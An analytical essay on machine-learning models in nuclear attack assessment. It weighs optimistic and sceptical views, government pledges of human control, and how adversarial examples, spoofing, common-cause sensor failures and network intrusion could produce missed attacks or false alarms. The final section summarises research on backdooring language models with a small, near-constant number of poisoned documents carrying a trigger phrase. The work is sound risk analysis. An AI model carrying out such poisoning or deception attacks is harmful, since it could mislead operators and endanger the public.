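Some analysts have come to doubt that human control is enough. In a December 2024 article, Saltini and Pan wrote that commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and governance frameworks. Shaw and colleagues report a concern among NTI's advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can undermine the information people use to make decisions. Writing for NTI in 2021, Hruby and Miller had already recommended tests against deception as well as a declaration on human authorisation, but Shaw and colleagues explain more explicitly why a declaration could fail.

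### Who became more hopeful about warning?

NTI's 2025 study lists "improved warning confidence" as the first of three opportunities that AI and other commercial technologies offer. Hruby and Miller had already expected AI to speed up processing and help crews judge an alert, so the optimism is not new. The study also describes the range of answers that 32 specialists gave in interviews, and states that it is not a consensus. The advice, however, has changed. Shaw and colleagues want the United States to emphasise innovation in its nuclear modernisation instead of replacing Cold War systems with newer versions. They ask Congress for a national commission on the subject and for new ways to work with technology companies. They recommend innovation even though they describe AI tools as unreliable and open to attack.

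Horowitz's position has changed more, though still not by much. In 2019 he and his co-authors regarded adversarial attack as an unsolved problem, and their hope for fewer false alarms was mostly about rule-based software. From 2022 to 2024 he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for emerging technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (spring 2026), he writes that machine learning might help too. If developers can build effective algorithms for early warning, faster recognition of a launch could give leaders time to think more carefully and make them less likely to act on a false warning.

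He supports this with a theory about trust. People often overrate a new technology at first and rely on it when they should not. After some failures they may underrate it, even as it improves, which he calls a "trust gap". With experience, their trust comes to match how well it works. His example of a trust gap is from the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that were already mature. Research suggests that the delay in adopting the newer rifles hurt their army. In nuclear warning, a military that distrusted a good model might lose the extra minutes its officers would have needed to discover that an alarm was false.

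By this argument, excluding learned models could itself cause an accident. This usefully corrects views that count only the dangers of adopting them. But the argument assumes that a model has a single level of effectiveness, which people learn from experience, and a model that an opponent can deceive has at least two. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary launches and 60% of the time on launches an opponent has prepared to fool it. Crews would see thousands of ordinary launches and probably no prepared ones, since an opponent would save the trick for a war. After ten years they would trust the model at about 99.9%, which would be right for ordinary launches but far too high in a real attack. They could learn the lower figure only from exercises that included realistic deception.

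Another of Horowitz's reasons for optimism, that "militaries want their systems to work", has a similar problem. He expects armed forces to test nuclear software strictly and to reject it if it has serious flaws. He considers the objection that militaries use computer systems full of known security holes, and replies that such a system works well until someone hacks it, whereas an algorithm may also fail without being attacked, because of poor training data or misuse. This is a good reason to expect caution about unreliable models, but a poor one to expect caution about models that are reliable in ordinary use and easy to deceive, because those also work well until someone attacks them.

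Horowitz has not withdrawn the earlier warning. He writes that adversaries or third parties might hack or spoof early-warning algorithms, and his conclusion lists data poisoning, hacking and spoofing among the sources of accidents. He also suggests that slightly too much distrust might be healthy in missile-attack detection, as a hedge against automation bias. However, he now thinks psychology and organisations will shape the risk more than the technology will. The works he cites on data poisoning and fooling neural networks date from 2014 to 2020, so his change of emphasis does not come from new evidence that defences have improved.

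SIPRI's October 2025 report also mentions that AI could detect attacks faster and perhaps give leaders more time, but only briefly, beside a long list of dangers. Boulanin had described the same benefit in 2019. Across these publications, analysts express slightly more hope about speed and everyday accuracy, Horowitz most clearly, but they give no comparable reason for hope about resistance to deception.

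### Doubts in Russia and China

SIPRI's 2024 survey reports related objections from experts in Russia and China. Researchers at the Russian defence ministry argue that current models lack transparency, interpretability, robustness and controllability, and that this is a major constraint on using AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Chinese defence experts say that their country's armed forces cannot yet develop AI that is trustworthy enough, and call this an obstacle to military AI in general, not specifically to nuclear warning.

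These experts do not necessarily support the exclusion position. In research on adversarial examples, "robustness" means resistance to a deliberate attack, but SIPRI defines it in the same survey as resilience to unusual situations or events. A model that failed in unfamiliar weather would lack robustness in SIPRI's sense even if nobody attacked it. The Russian researchers may have had either meaning in mind, or both. They also describe the weakness as an obstacle to integration, which may mean they hope to overcome it.

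Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, took a similar position in December 2024. In an interview that Su and colleagues quote, he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said AI was entering some routine operations in his forces, but nobody had fully studied it even there. He objected to letting a machine decide because the technology was immature. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance, raises a concern more relevant to attack assessment. He writes that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency.

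States must weigh these doubts against strong pressure to react quickly. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. The pressure is worst in South Asia. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI.

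Faster software would help less than the figure suggests. A classifier might identify the missile from its speed and path, but it could not determine what the missile carried. If a model gave Pakistan's officers an answer in five seconds, they would have 25 to 40 seconds left to check for error or deception. The states with the least time have the strongest motive to rely on a learned model, even though they are the least able to question its output.

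### What governments have promised

Governments have made several commitments about AI and nuclear weapons since 2022. Su and colleagues trace most of them in their March 2025 paper, and their October report adds the American policy document:

| Date | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Working paper by France, Britain and the United States | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
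| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| November 2023 | American-led declaration on military AI, with 58 states by November 2024 | No nuclear clause; an earlier draft had one |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action from an international summit on military AI (REAIM), with more than 60 states | Same wording as the 2022 working paper |
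| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 | The use of force in general |

The 2022 wording arguably covers attack assessment as well as the order to launch, because it includes the word "informing", and a report of incoming missiles informs the president's decision. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision, so their statement does not extend to the warning on which a decision might rest. It was still important for China, which attended the 2024 summit without endorsing its blueprint.

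Even the wider wording requires only human control and involvement. An officer who reads a classifier's label, thinks it plausible and passes it on is involved. A government could therefore keep the 2022 promise while using learned models throughout the warning chain. Horowitz overstates the commitments when he says, in a note, that China, France, Britain and the United States will not integrate AI into key nuclear decision-making. In the statements he cites, the governments promise human control, which still allows extensive use of AI. Elsewhere he makes this distinction himself, suggesting that states could agree to keep a person in the loop for launches even if they use AI to recognise patterns in early warning.

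The nuclear clause disappeared from the American-led declaration during 2023. After consultations with allies, a US official said the subject needed "much more discussion". The October report adds that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected to the principle in private meetings. They feared that a promise of human control would make the use of nuclear weapons by a human seem legitimate.

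In a March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues compared five initiatives on military AI: the three in the table from 2023 and 2024 that are specifically about military AI, a Chinese position paper from 2021, and a call to action from the first REAIM summit in 2023. They found an entry under "adversarial attack" for only one, the 2024 blueprint. That entry lists AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations, which are mostly ways to use AI against an enemy. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or data poisoning.

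Some provisions of the American-led declaration would help indirectly against adversarial attacks. They call for testing and monitoring throughout a system's life, and for data sources that military staff can audit. Auditing could expose poisoned data, and testing could reveal a weakness to adversarial examples if the testers tried to fool the model. However, the declaration is not binding and applies to military AI in general.

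American lawmakers concentrated on the launch. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in 2023 would have barred the government from spending money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", but would not have covered a classifier that gave the president a false warning. General Cotton, testifying to the Senate for Strategic Command in March 2025, likewise reserved final authority on nuclear use for humans. Britain's defence ministry said a little more about the technology. Answering a parliamentary question about AI in NC3 in February 2025, it said research was under way to identify and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications.

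As they prepared for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons took a broader view, which covered the process leading to a decision as well as the decision itself. In an April 2025 working paper, a group of them called the Stockholm Initiative linked nuclear risk to design flaws, biased data and algorithms, and "potential misuse or malicious use" of AI. Malicious use usually means using AI to do harm, but the phrase could also cover deceiving someone else's AI. An earlier paper by Austria and others warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation".

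The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward forum for agreeing on human control. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside it, and as of March 2025, when Su and colleagues wrote, its members had not reached consensus at a review conference since 2010. The United States had raised AI in nuclear command, control and communications with the other four nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, but Russia was reportedly reluctant to join a shared commitment on human control. By June 2025, according to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of commitment to human control.

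Su and colleagues offer a political explanation for the narrow focus on the launch decision. A state can promise to keep a human in the loop without changing its weapons, strategy or alert levels. To commit to a limit on learned models in attack assessment, it would have to reveal something about how its warning system works, and other states could hardly verify what it said. AI software does not usually change how a radar or a missile looks from the outside, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect the code.

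One of their own proposals addresses deception directly. States could develop a norm against poisoning the data on which safety-critical systems depend, and could cooperate on detecting such attacks. They might begin with the threat they all face from terrorists and other non-state groups, and later exchange results from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. A state planning a first strike would ignore the norm. But intelligence services might plant corrupted data years before any war, with no plan to start one, and a norm could make their governments consider what would happen if that data caused a false alarm.

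## Does the comparison with electronic warfare hold for attack assessment?

The comparison with electronic warfare depends on both sides having many chances to fail and recover. Zhang and colleagues write that in a conflict both sides will fail, "likely often". They had in mind a search for hidden vehicles, which can continue after a missed target.

The comparison with electronic warfare may not hold for attack assessment, for two reasons. A warning system may face its first serious attempt at deception minutes before a president decides whether to launch. And RAND tested only whether an enemy could hide something, whereas in nuclear warning the worse error may be to report an attack that isn't happening.

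### When the first deception may be the only one

Engineers in RAND's cycle need days or weeks to develop a patch. Johnson and Krabill (2020), citing open sources, write in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* that NORAD's operators have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. Falcone and colleagues put the time at under two minutes. Nobody can retrain a model in that time. Crews might not even learn that someone had deceived the model. Johnson and Krabill think an AI-enhanced cyberattack on nuclear systems would be almost impossible to detect before leaders had to decide.

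Zhang and colleagues point out, as reassurance, that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it. But an opponent planning a nuclear strike may need the attack to work only once, and has good reason to save its best method for that strike.

One reply is that a nuclear war would probably not start without warning. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US arms control agency of whether ICBMs could escape before enemy warheads arrived, notes that strategic analysts found a surprise attack the least credible scenario and thought a nuclear exchange more likely to follow extreme tension or a major conventional war. In a conventional war, both sides might jam radars and fire shorter-range missiles for weeks, and the warning command could study the enemy's methods and adapt, as wartime radar engineers did.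 This is a good reply, but the command would be practising against methods the enemy was willing to reveal.

Governments could also make the first deception less decisive by giving the president longer to decide. Falcone and colleagues favour "decide-under-attack", a posture proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike that forces would carry out even if the president died. The delay would let crews wait for more sensor reports, or for confirmation that warheads had landed, and the president would cancel the order if the warning proved false.

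Falcone and colleagues admit that an opponent might fake an attack across several systems, wait for the president's order, and then cut communications so that the cancellation never arrived. They answer that the delay would help, and that other channels would still work because no warheads had destroyed them. Their proposal would give crews time to discover that an alarm was false, but not time to repair the model that raised it. It does less against a hidden attack, because the president can't order a delayed response to something that nobody has reported.

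### Can peacetime supply the practice?

Rivals test missiles, jam radars and break into networks in peacetime, so a warning command has some experience of their methods. But this experience is biased towards weaker methods, because an enemy would save its best one. Probing nuclear systems is also more dangerous than probing ordinary radars. Johnson and Krabill note that in the early stages of a cyber operation the victim usually cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. They write that Chinese analysts regard any intrusion into China's nuclear command network as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants information. Peacetime probing that gave both sides useful practice might therefore start a crisis.

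A red team can safely test a warning model by altering recorded sensor data in thousands of ways and seeing which changes fool it, without launching anything. Wartime radar engineers had no comparable way to rehearse. A military that did such testing seriously could go through many rounds of attack and repair before any war.

The record of American missile defence gives reason to doubt that militaries will test so thoroughly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) finds that the intercept tests through 2018 did not include realistic decoys and other countermeasures that should be expected in a real attack. In 2004, the Pentagon fielded its main system for defending the United States against ICBMs. According to the Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*, the system was first tested against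 an ICBM-class target with simple countermeasures in May 2017. The Pentagon judged that test a success.

Red-team trials on stored data are cheap and can stay secret, whereas intercept tests need real rockets and their failures are hard to hide. Developers of a warning model would therefore have fewer excuses for avoiding realistic tests. But missile-defence testers spent years without using realistic decoys, even though specialists had known about decoys since the 1950s. An outsider has little reason to assume that a secret programme would do better against adversarial examples, which are newer and less familiar.

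### Sixty years of decoys and jamming

Missile defence also offers the closest historical evidence on how deception works against missile sensors. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how both superpowers began in the 1950s to develop ways to deceive missile defences. They tried inflatable decoys, jammers, radar-absorbing coatings and chaff, which is a cloud of metal strips or wires that reflects radar. By 1978 the United States had spent more than $1.9 billion on its main countermeasures programme, or $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars.

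Defenders adapted to chaff, decoys and jammers without fighting a nuclear war. Each target-tracking radar in the American Nike-Zeus system could follow only one object at a time. According to *Chapter 2. NIKE-X SYSTEM*, part of a Bell Laboratories history, designers changed their whole approach once they assumed that Soviet missiles would carry these devices. They were responding to a forecast, since nobody had used the devices against them.

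In 1961 Soviet engineers went further and flew three countermeasures against their own System A, an experimental missile defence at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Its chief designer, Grigory Kisunko, later wrote that operators could tell the inflatable decoys from the real target and intercepted the target early. The second device failed to open. The third was a jammer, which he said the operators defeated by changing how their radar sent its pulses. Kisunko had an interest in remembering the tests this way, and the institute that built the devices recorded that a state commission "highly appreciated" them after further flights. But if his account of the jammer is right, the operators found a way to defeat it during an exercise, which is what defenders of the comparison need to show.

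The same history also shows that attackers can find it hard to build deceptive devices that work. The US Navy took nearly three years to deliver devices meant to help its Polaris missiles get past the Soviet Galosh defence, and they would not have worked. The designers had cut the chaff and set the jammers for the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for Galosh's low-frequency radars to detect. Developing chaff took the United States almost a decade. In 1969 the Air Force concluded that the least risky way through a sophisticated defence was to send warheads without deceptive devices.

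CSIS argues from such cases that the attacker has only one chance too, which is the best reply to the one-chance objection. A deceptive device may take years to design and test, while the defender can update its software quickly and in secret. CSIS compares the contest to a game of cat and mouse "against an invisible cat". A state that cannot find out whether its deception still works would be reckless to stake a nuclear war on it.

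This reply is weaker when the target is a learned model. Flight tests were a large part of the attacker's difficulty, and a single test could cost as much as $100 million by 1991. An attacker with a stolen copy of a model could run millions of trials on a computer, although the attacker's rockets would still have to fly as the computer predicted. Secret updates may also protect a learned model less than CSIS's argument implies, because attacks designed for one model often work on another, as they did in RAND's experiment on photographs.

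A more basic difficulty in applying this history to attack assessment is that engineers built these devices to stop interceptors from finding the warheads, not to stop a government from noticing the attack. An attacker that releases 50 decoys accepts that the enemy's radars will detect something coming, and the decoys may even make the attack look larger. The fighting in Ukraine, where American-built defences have intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures, has added more experience of interception. The best-known false warnings of nuclear attack had accidental causes, and there is no well-documented case of an enemy deliberately deceiving a nuclear warning system.

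### Why hiding and faking are different problems

An enemy has to fool the software in nearly every frame to hide a vehicle from a video camera, but may need to fool it only once to make it report a vehicle that isn't there. RAND's evidence that hiding a vehicle is hard therefore does not show that faking one is hard, and the study's own arithmetic supports this distinction.

In RAND's example, software that misses a vehicle in 99% of video frames still detects it once every 3.3 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues think is often enough for well-designed software to track it. Now suppose that another attack makes the software see a vehicle where there is none, and works in only 1% of frames. By the same sum, the software reports a false vehicle every 3.3 seconds. A success rate of 99% looks inadequate for hiding, while 1% is plenty for faking. (This is an illustration and not a model of any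 real warning system.)

The obvious remedy is to ignore isolated detections and require, say, three in a row. If errors in successive frames are independent, the chance that three consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 30 frames a second, a false run of three would appear about once every nine hours.

However, requiring several detections in a row also helps an enemy who wants to hide. If the software sees a real object in only 1% of frames, it will also get three correct detections in a row only once every nine hours. A Minuteman missile's engines burn for about 175 seconds, according to McDonnell Douglas, so the software would have roughly a 0.5% chance of confirming such a missile during the burn. Changing the number of frames required can make either faking or hiding harder, but not both.

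The nine-hour figure also depends heavily on the attack's success in one frame being independent of its success in the next. If the faking attack still succeeds in 1% of frames overall, but has a 90% chance of succeeding again in the frame after a success, its successes come in bursts and a run of three appears about every 41 seconds. If a single pattern fools every frame, the software confirms the false object in a tenth of a second. Because successive frames are so alike, an adversarial pattern is more likely to succeed in bursts or in every frame than at random.

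The frame rate also matters. The spinning American warning satellites of the 1970s scanned each place about once every ten seconds, or about 17 times during a 175-second burn. If an attack succeeded on 99% of scans, with independent errors, it would hide the whole burn in about 84% of attempts. RAND's reassuring calculation holds for video but not for a sensor that scans this rarely.

### What would a convincing fake require?

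Despite this arithmetic, faking a missile attack may be hard in practice. An infrared satellite detects extremely bright sources of heat, and an opponent without access to the data would have to produce one.

A real rocket would be bright enough, and a state could launch one with a harmless payload and adjust the engine burn so that a classifier labelled it an attack. But the satellite would also record where the rocket came from, so the state would be inviting retaliation. A third party would find it hard to launch from another country's territory. Most plausible ways to fake an attack therefore involve getting false data into a network.

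The fake would also have to be large. McDonnell Douglas calculated that a serious Soviet first strike would have to hit at least 50 urgent targets in the first few minutes, including bomber bases and command centres. Covering the Minuteman missiles' escape routes for even an instant would take 13 two-megaton warheads. The company concluded that nuclear explosions on or over the United States would confirm the warning before any Minuteman could leave its silo. An opponent can't produce explosions by deceiving a classifier, so leaders who waited for them would be safe from a purely electronic fake. However, the study considered the Soviet forces of its time, and a president who feared losing the silos might not wait.

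People have used the size of a reported attack to judge whether a warning was real. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the system reported only five American ICBMs. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later explained that he had doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with so few.

A small fake might still succeed if it resembled an opening move that the other side feared. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, uses the example of January 1995, when a scientific rocket launched from Norway set off a Russian alert. He considers the rocket's path alongside the effects of a high-altitude nuclear explosion. X-rays from the explosion would ionise the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, and that layer would blind early-warning radars by absorbing their signals. An attacker might use one missile this way to hide the rest, so a lone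 missile is not always reassuring.

A deceiver could also make a real attack look small. Critics of launch on warning in 1971 worried that an opponent would keep its first wave small enough to pass for an accident. McDonnell Douglas replied that even the smallest useful first wave would be too large and too well coordinated to be mistaken for an accident. This reply assumes that the sensors count correctly. If a trick hid 99 missiles in every 100 from a classifier, a salvo of 200 would on average appear as two. Attack assessment is supposed to judge both whether an attack is real and how large it is, and here the defender would detect the launch but misjudge its size.

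### Who would want each error?

A state planning a first strike wants the warning system to miss or undercount its missiles. Hiding them for even a few minutes would help, because the delay would use up much of the defender's time to decide. Falcone and colleagues add that the attacker might combine real missiles with cyberattacks that create doubt about the warning, hoping that an overwhelmed president would fail to respond. If the deception fails, the attacker faces retaliation.

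An attacker may face retaliation even if the deception works. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the United States would respond to a genuine attack whether or not it had the option of launching before the warheads landed. On this view, the option makes a decision to use nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false. An attacker would still gain by destroying missiles in their silos, because the response would be smaller. But for a country whose submarines can retaliate, the argument implies that a false alarm is more dangerous than a missed attack. RAND's omission of false positives is therefore a serious gap in applying its findings to the United States.

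Strategists call a war that a third party deliberately provokes between two other countries a catalytic nuclear war. During the Cold War, they feared that a small or new nuclear power might start one between the United States and the Soviet Union. James Johnson, who also co-wrote the 2020 article with Krabill, describes several fictional versions in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In one, an unknown group deceives two rival states so that each blames the other, and one of them strikes first because it believes an attack is coming.

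Johnson acknowledges that a catalytic war has never happened. He thinks a direct attack on early-warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make such an attack easier. His scenarios rely mostly on social media, faked videos and hacked networks, which could deceive leaders whether or not a learned model classified the sensor data. The scenarios therefore give good reason to worry about false alarms, but less reason to single out learned models.

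A state might instead want a rival to stop trusting its own warning system. It could cause repeated false alarms until crews began to dismiss them, and then attack. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar result in their search for vehicles, where decoys could produce so many false reports that the defender had to ignore the AI. Falcone and colleagues warn that cyberattacks can reduce trust in early warning during a crisis. No single fake would need to be convincing, and the attacker might not mind if crews discovered the deception, since that would also make them doubt the system.

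| Opponent | Error it wants | Cost to the opponent if the deception fails | Defender's chance to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hiding a first strike | Missed or undercounted attack | Full retaliation | Small, unless a long war comes first |
| Third party provoking a war | One convincing false alarm | Low if it stays anonymous | Only from attempts that the defender notices |
| State discrediting a rival's warning | Many false alarms | Low; it can try again | Good, because the attacks repeat |

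The comparison with electronic warfare fits a campaign of repeated false alarms best, because the defender can study each attempt and retrain the model. CSIS argues that the attacker cannot be sure of success. That uncertainty should help to deter a first strike, but it does much less to deter a third party, who can try a method that may not work, fail without being blamed and try another. Even a fake that the crews eventually catch could do harm. Johnson and Krabill expect that the alert might lead each side to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces.

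### An opponent can choose the moment

Developers usually report a model's error rate over a large collection of ordinary cases. This rate helps predict accidents, which happen without regard to the consequences, but it is of little use for predicting errors caused by deliberate deception, because an opponent can choose the case and the time.

Suppose a model fails whenever sunlight strikes a satellite's sensor at one unusual angle, which happens for one hour a year. The model would be right about 99.99% of the time, and most buyers would call it excellent. An opponent who knew about the angle would wait for that hour. The 1983 Soviet alarm came from a rare alignment of the sun, high clouds and a satellite, and anyone who could predict that alignment could have exploited it.

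In 1971, analysts at McDonnell Douglas judged the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system to be negligible, and the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measured different things to be "infinitesimal". That reasoning is sound for independent accidents, but an opponent who set out to deceive both systems would make the false alarms coincide.

Political conditions matter as much as technical ones. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis expect the worst of their rivals and check less carefully who is responsible for an attack. He notes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack.

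Leaders who reasoned perfectly would have the same problem. In an invented example, a sensor report is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than at other times. If officers thought before the report that the chance of an attack was one in a million, they should now put it at about 0.1% and suspect a fault. If a severe crisis had already led them to put the chance at one in 100, the same report should raise it to about 91%. A government that sounded the alarm at 90% would ignore the report in peacetime and act on it in the crisis, although the sensor and the software had performed identically both times.

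An opponent who wanted to cause a false alarm would therefore wait for a crisis. One who wanted to hide an attack might prefer a quiet period, when crews would attribute a weak or partial signal to a fault. To learn how a model would perform against either opponent, a developer would have to measure missed attacks and false alarms separately, use inputs that a red team had prepared for each purpose, and run the trials with the alarm thresholds and procedures that crews would use in each situation.

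## Can independent sensors and closed networks contain the problem?

Analysts who treat deception as an engineering risk rely heavily on two safeguards. An opponent would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once, and would have to do it from outside the closed networks that carry the data. American nuclear posture also depends on the first safeguard. According to Su and colleagues, the US departments of Defense and State use "launch under attack" for an option in which warning information from multiple independent sensors establishes that an attack is under way. But independent sensors can still send their data over the same network to the same software.

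### Why infrared and radar are hard to fool together

An infrared satellite detects a missile only while its engines burn, whereas a ground radar picks up echoes from the missile or its warheads several minutes later and thousands of kilometres away. A trick that works on one usually does not affect the other. For example, a coating that absorbs radio waves does not dim the exhaust that the satellite detects.

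Faking an attack on both kinds of sensor is harder still, because the two sets of data have to agree. Crews can work out from the burn roughly where and when a missile should come into a radar's view. An opponent who faked a burn would also need false echoes with the right timing, direction and speed on every radar covering the path. The transmitter for these echoes generally has to be within the radar's view, so faking an attack over the Arctic would probably mean putting it on an aircraft, a rocket or a satellite.

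Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about their search for hidden vehicles. They write that adversarial attacks are currently limited to one kind of sensor, so a printed patch that fools a camera would not fool a radar or a radio receiver. Their evidence here is weaker than in the rest of the study. They cite research on combining several models and an interview with an expert at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but they did not test an attack on all three sensors together.

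The benefit also depends on how crews combine the reports. Suppose an opponent can make each of two sensors fail 1% of the time, independently. If crews need both sensors to confirm an attack, a fake succeeds 0.01% of the time, but a real attack goes unconfirmed 1.99% of the time, because blinding either sensor is enough. If crews need only one sensor, the two figures are reversed. Compared with a single sensor, either rule makes one error much rarer but nearly doubles the other.

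### When failures share a cause

The 0.01% figure holds only if the failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. That cause produces a double false alarm 0.1% of the time. The remaining false alarms, 0.9% for each sensor, coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent sensors. In general, if each sensor fails with probability *p* and a share *s* of the failures has a common cause, both fail together with probability *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)². Engineers who assess backup equipment in nuclear power stations use much the same calculation.

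Adding a third sensor, with the same 1% rate and the same shared cause, makes surprisingly little difference:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Two sensors both wrong | Three sensors all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| One tenth | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.50% | 0.50% |

A third sensor cuts the risk a hundredfold if the sensors are independent, but by less than a tenth if a tenth of their failures share a cause. In the second case, a military would gain more by finding and removing the shared cause than by buying another radar. These figures are invented, and they understate the risk in one respect because they are based on the shared cause occurring at random. An opponent who discovered it could trigger it deliberately, and both sensors might then fail almost every time.

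Training data could give learned models a shared source of error. If one simulation of a foreign missile supplied both the heat signature for the infrared model and the track for the radar model, a mistake in the intelligence behind the simulation would affect both. Developers who have infrared and radar recordings of the same launch would also naturally label them from the same list, so one wrong entry would put the same error in both models' training data.

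Fusion software can also undermine the sensors' independence. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department's arms control bureau, is mainly concerned about combined data because analysts and policymakers often see only the output, without knowing which data produced it or whether someone has manipulated those data. A learned fusion model might also come to rely mostly on one of its inputs. If it relied mostly on infrared data, an opponent who fooled the satellite might cause the model to report an attack with high confidence while the radars detected nothing.

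Some countries may already combine their data in this way. Wehsener and colleagues think that Perimetr, Russia's secret system for ordering retaliation, probably relies on AI-driven software that combines sensor readings to warn of a nuclear strike. Su and colleagues think that China collects and analyses data from its warning satellites and radars at joint command posts, though not necessarily with AI. Combining the data in one place helps crews compare it, but also lets an intruder alter all of it from there.

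### Three sensors and one pedestrian

The simplest way to settle a disagreement among sensors is a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues at RAND doubt that this is good enough for real operations. Their main evidence is a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The researchers used the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report to reconstruct what the software did.

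Investigators judged the road adequately lit, but the camera did not detect the woman until two seconds before the impact. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it started tracking her as a new object and discarded its record of where she had been. It also treated anything it classified as "other" as stationary. When it identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

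Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. However, the crash did not test voting. Zhang and colleagues infer that the car trusted each sensor's detections as they appeared, without combining them. The crash is better evidence that sensors relying on different physics can fail on the same unusual object, in this case a person with a bicycle away from any crossing. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, whereas an opponent would look for such objects.

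Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. The safety board reported that this version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems do the same by keeping a continuous record of each object and matching new detections to it, whatever the object's current label.

That advice suits missile warning well. The system would keep tracking a missile whose label flickered between "ICBM" and "satellite launch", and crews could see that the label was unstable. Ballistic missiles also follow predictable paths after their engines stop, so a fake would have to obey the laws of motion from one observation to the next. Voting is less useful because dual phenomenology usually involves only two kinds of sensor, which leaves no majority when they disagree. Someone then has to decide which one to trust.

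### How closed is a closed network?

Zhang and colleagues' confidence in combined sensors depends on excluding attacks that require first breaking into a network. They expect an enemy to find it much harder to trick three types of sensor at once "without a digital injection method". An enemy with such a method would not need a heat source, a transmitter over the Arctic or a patch the size of a football field. The relevant evidence would then be RAND's digital experiments, in which detection fell almost to zero, rather than the film from the desert.

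The two safeguards therefore provide less protection than they seem to, because the independence of the sensors depends on the network staying closed. If an intruder can write data into the computers that combine the satellite and radar reports, it no longer matters that the sensors rely on different physics.

Wehsener and colleagues think that even those who run NC3 should probably follow a common rule in computer security, "assume breach", and plan as if an intruder were already inside. One of their examples is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The plant's control system had no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), but the software got in anyway, probably on a portable drive. Another example is the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to a widely used program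 for managing networks. Thousands of organisations, including American government agencies, installed the update.

Both cases show that isolation and trusted suppliers can fail, but neither involved a missile-warning network, which has stricter protection than an office computer. Wehsener and colleagues note that much of the older American equipment is analogue, which limits what an intruder can do with software. They expect its replacements to bring new vulnerabilities, though they presume that organisations such as Strategic Command would set up processes to reduce the risk.

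A learned model adds traffic to a closed network, because developers have to take sensor recordings out for training and bring new versions of the model in. The engineering-risk position makes this harder to avoid, because it relies on rapid updates to defeat each new trick. Every update crosses the barrier meant to keep intruders out, and the SolarWinds hackers got in through software updates. A warning command could inspect each update for weeks before installing it, but it would lose much of the speed that made the comparison with electronic warfare attractive.

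### How little poisoned data is needed

An opponent who cannot enter the warning network might still reach the model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stayed nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly's team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

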